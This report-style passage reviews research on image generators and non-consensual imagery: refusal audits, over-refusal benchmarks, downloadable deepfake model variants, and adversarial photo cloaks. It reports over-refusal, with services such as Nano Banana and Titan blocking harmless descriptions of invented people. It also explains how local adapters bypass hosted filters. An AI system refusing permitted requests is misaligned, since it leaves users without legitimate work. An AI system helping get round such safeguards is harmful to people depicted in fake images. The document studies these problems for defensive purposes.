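Naming the subject in the prompt made a large difference. The Runway generator and the two from Amazon refused about 80% of prompts that named the subject, including almost every request for a named celebrity. Nearly all the prompts they did not refuse were for logos. When prompts only described the subject, the 14 generators refused 7–8% on average and produced a recognisable subject for 27–28%.

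Celebrities were among the subjects that the generators refused least often, but they were also the least likely to be recognisable. Descriptions without a name produced a recognisable celebrity in 7–8% of cases, compared with 47–48% for superheroes. One possible reason, according to Hoag and colleagues, is that their descriptions of celebrities were often generic. Many men are lean with short dark hair and blue eyes, while a superhero's description can include something as distinctive as a golden lasso. They also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in finished images.

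The AI model used to judge the pictures may have contributed too. In a separate check on 14,809 images, it was right 67.7% of the time about whether an image contained a recognisable subject, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no". This accuracy and its other published scores imply that it found about 86% of the images that contained the subject and wrongly flagged nearly half of those that did not. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the celebrity pictures, because only 7–8% of them were counted as recognisable. Its errors evidently vary with the kind of picture, so applying a single error rate would not correct the results. It may also recognise fewer faces than costumes.

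The refusal rates don't depend on that model, but they are uncertain for other reasons. The services did not explain why they refused prompts, and Nano Banana returned only an "unknown" error, which the team counted as a refusal because other services had refused the same prompts.

Sony also has an interest in the results, because it makes films, music and video games and benefits from evidence that other companies' generators reproduce protected characters. One of the characters tested, Aloy, comes from its own Horizon games. But the refusal rates come from the other companies' own systems, which leaves little room for Sony's interest to distort them. The audit counts every recognisable subject the same way, even in a parody or a picture that the owner would have licensed. Hoag and colleagues state that their results do not assess legal risk.

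All the prompts were text, so the audit did not test how these services treat an uploaded photo of a private person. Repeating it on ChatGPT with uploads could be difficult because OpenAI's current policy bans "unsolicited safety testing", though it allows research, evaluation and benchmarking. It isn't clear which rule would apply to an uninvited test of whether ChatGPT will undress people in photos. If OpenAI read the ban broadly, the public would have to rely on the company's own figures for the uses that matter most to third parties.

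### Requests refused by mistake

The Sony audit gives some indirect evidence of over-refusal. Nano Banana failed to return a picture for 39% of the shorter descriptions of celebrities and 34% of the longer ones, though none of them named anyone. It produced a recognisable celebrity for only 12% of the shorter descriptions and 8% of the longer ones. Titan refused 18% of the shorter descriptions and 39% of the longer ones. Someone who wanted an invented actor for a book cover could easily have typed a similar description. Some of these refusals may still have been correct, because a service can make a picture, detect that it resembles a famous person and withhold it.

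*OVERT* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 4,600 prompts that sound harmful but are not, spread across nine categories. It also includes 1,785 harmful prompts. The study found over-refusal in leading image generators across many of the categories. Rewriting the prompts to sound safer often changed what the user had asked for, so it was not a satisfactory solution. Because the prompts were synthetic and chosen to be confusing, the refusal rates show where filters make mistakes but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

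Even a good filter can block more harmless requests than abusive ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to edit a photo of a person is abusive, and that a filter stops 99% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 990 abusive ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Most of the harmless requests would be trivial, such as edits for a birthday card, and many people would accept losing ten of them to prevent one fake nude. They might not accept a filter that blocked 10% of harmless requests, or one that mostly stopped unflattering cartoons. An outsider can't tell which kind of filter a company has without a figure for wrongly blocked requests.

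Measuring over-refusal is harder when the request concerns a third party. In a benchmark made only of prompts and pictures, researchers can't label such a request correctly because they don't know who is asking or what the person shown has agreed to. They could recruit volunteers to upload their own photos and request everyday edits, such as new haircuts or holiday clothes, then count the refusals. A second group could upload photos of a friend who has consented in writing. The study would show how often a developer's caution about third parties leads to refusals for people who have wronged no one.

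### Models that anyone can download

A hosted service's filters have no effect on a copy of a model that runs on someone's own computer. The models in the Sony audit were unaltered, and FLUX.1-dev rarely produced a recognisable celebrity from a description alone. But users can alter an open model by adding an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Although AlignGuard uses adapters to make a generator safer, an adapter trained on pictures of one person makes it less safe by enabling it to draw someone it previously could not.

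*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) analysed the descriptions and download figures of models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two popular model-sharing sites. It found almost 35,000 model variants designed to depict a real, identifiable person, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and the people depicted ranged from international stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant takes a small set of photos and a good home computer.

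Fifteen million downloads across 35,000 variants average about 430 each. The total doesn't show how many people downloaded the variants, since one person may have downloaded hundreds, or what people made with them. Ding and colleagues describe tens of thousands of variants as designed to produce non-consensual intimate images. The Oxford study supports a slightly weaker claim, because it counted all models of identifiable people and found signs of sexual intent in many. Even so, it shows that typed prompts now put far more people at risk than those famous enough to appear in a developer's training data.

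The variants broke the rules of the sites that hosted them. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai went further and banned all models and images of real people. Its earlier rules had tried to separate acceptable pictures of real people from sexual ones, which is hard for a site that hosts models because the same model can produce both. A complete ban is easier to enforce, but it also removes models made for satire and models people made of themselves.

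Many of the models survived the ban. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face that had previously been on Civitai. Banned material had also found a new home after February 2018, when Reddit banned a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers that specialised in putting celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Ding and colleagues report that many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes, which combined a pornography site with a technical help forum.

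Banning models from one site can still help, because people who are merely curious may not follow the models to a less convenient site, and victims have one fewer place to search. But no site can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Many people who make these images never use an image model directly. They upload a single photo to a nudification app, which returns a fake nude within minutes and requires no technical skill. To show where others could intervene, Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind such images into 11 categories, including the search engines and advertisements that lead users to the apps, the app stores that distribute them and the payment companies that collect the fees. Civitai's change of policy suggests that payment companies can be especially effective, because a site that can ignore a stranger's complaint may be unable to operate without card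 payments. But payment companies answer to neither the artists nor the victims, and they can just as easily press a site to remove lawful erotic art.

### Protecting one's own pictures

If filters and bans are unreliable, people may want to protect their pictures before posting them. Glaze, a tool that Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for artists. It makes small changes to a drawing that people barely notice but that lead a generator trained on it to learn the wrong style. Similar tools for photographs aim to spoil any later edit. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, describe several designs, and a common one can be written as

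minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖² subject to |δ_i| ≤ η for every value i in the picture

Here x is the original photo, δ is the change added to it, and E is the part of the generator that turns a picture into numbers. The software looks for a δ that makes the photo's numbers resemble those of an unrelated target t. The limit η keeps each alteration too small for people to see. The result is often called a cloak.

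Unlike an opt-out list, which works only if the developer honours it, a cloak gives the third party some control without requiring anyone's cooperation. But the cloak must withstand any software later used on the picture, and the owner can't update it on copies that others already have. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools for artists and found that ordinary, freely available image processing greatly weakened them. They concluded that the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

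Qiwei and colleagues tested four photo cloaks against the use that people in photographs have most reason to fear. Earlier tests had mostly used edits such as placing the subject in a different setting. To avoid undressing anyone real, the team generated 648 pictures of clothed adults, covering two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. They then used an older version of Stable Diffusion to try to produce nude versions. The results received a score of

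D = 1 − (N + E) / 2

In this formula, N is 1 if software detects any exposed intimate body part and 0 otherwise, while E measures how much skin is exposed, up to 1. A score of 1 means the result was not sexualized at all. The following averages come from the condition most favourable to the cloaks, in which the software that made each cloak was given the exact part of the picture the edit would change.

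| Cloak | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.489 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.328 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.420 |
| DiffVax | 0.641 |
| AdvPaint | 0.951 |

Two of the cloaks produced worse average scores than no cloak. DiffVax did better but added plainly visible noise, so few people would want to post the result. Only AdvPaint clearly worked, but its advantage depended on knowing exactly where the edit would fall, which nobody posting a photo can know. Its score dropped when the edit differed from the expected one, even by amounts that standard editing software introduces automatically, and fell to 0.283 in one condition.

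The PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint cloaks also made it much harder for a face-matching program to match people in the edited pictures to the originals. In the favourable condition, PhotoGuard lowered the match score from 0.602 to 0.104. But people who know someone can recognise them from less than a program needs, such as their clothes, their kitchen or the account that posted the original, so a low match score does not prevent the harm of being identified in a fake nude. Qiwei and colleagues rightly refuse to count a sexualized picture as a success for the defence merely because the face has changed.

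The usual measures of a cloak's success barely reflected whether it had prevented nudity. One standard measure compares the pixels of an edited picture with and without the cloak, and its correlation with the protection score was only −0.16. A cloak can greatly change the colours of a wall while leaving the body nude. Qiwei and colleagues used PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, to estimate how satisfying the result would be for the person who asked for it. Its correlation with the protection score was −0.73, so PickScore tended to be higher when the protection failed.

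Qiwei and colleagues tested the cloaks on one old generator, the same one earlier researchers had designed and tested them for. Their experiment can't show how well the cloaks would work against a current commercial editor, and they don't claim that a better cloak is impossible. Even with a better cloak, the colleague would have to cloak every new picture, persuade friends and employers to do the same, and accept that the staff photo has been online without a cloak for years.
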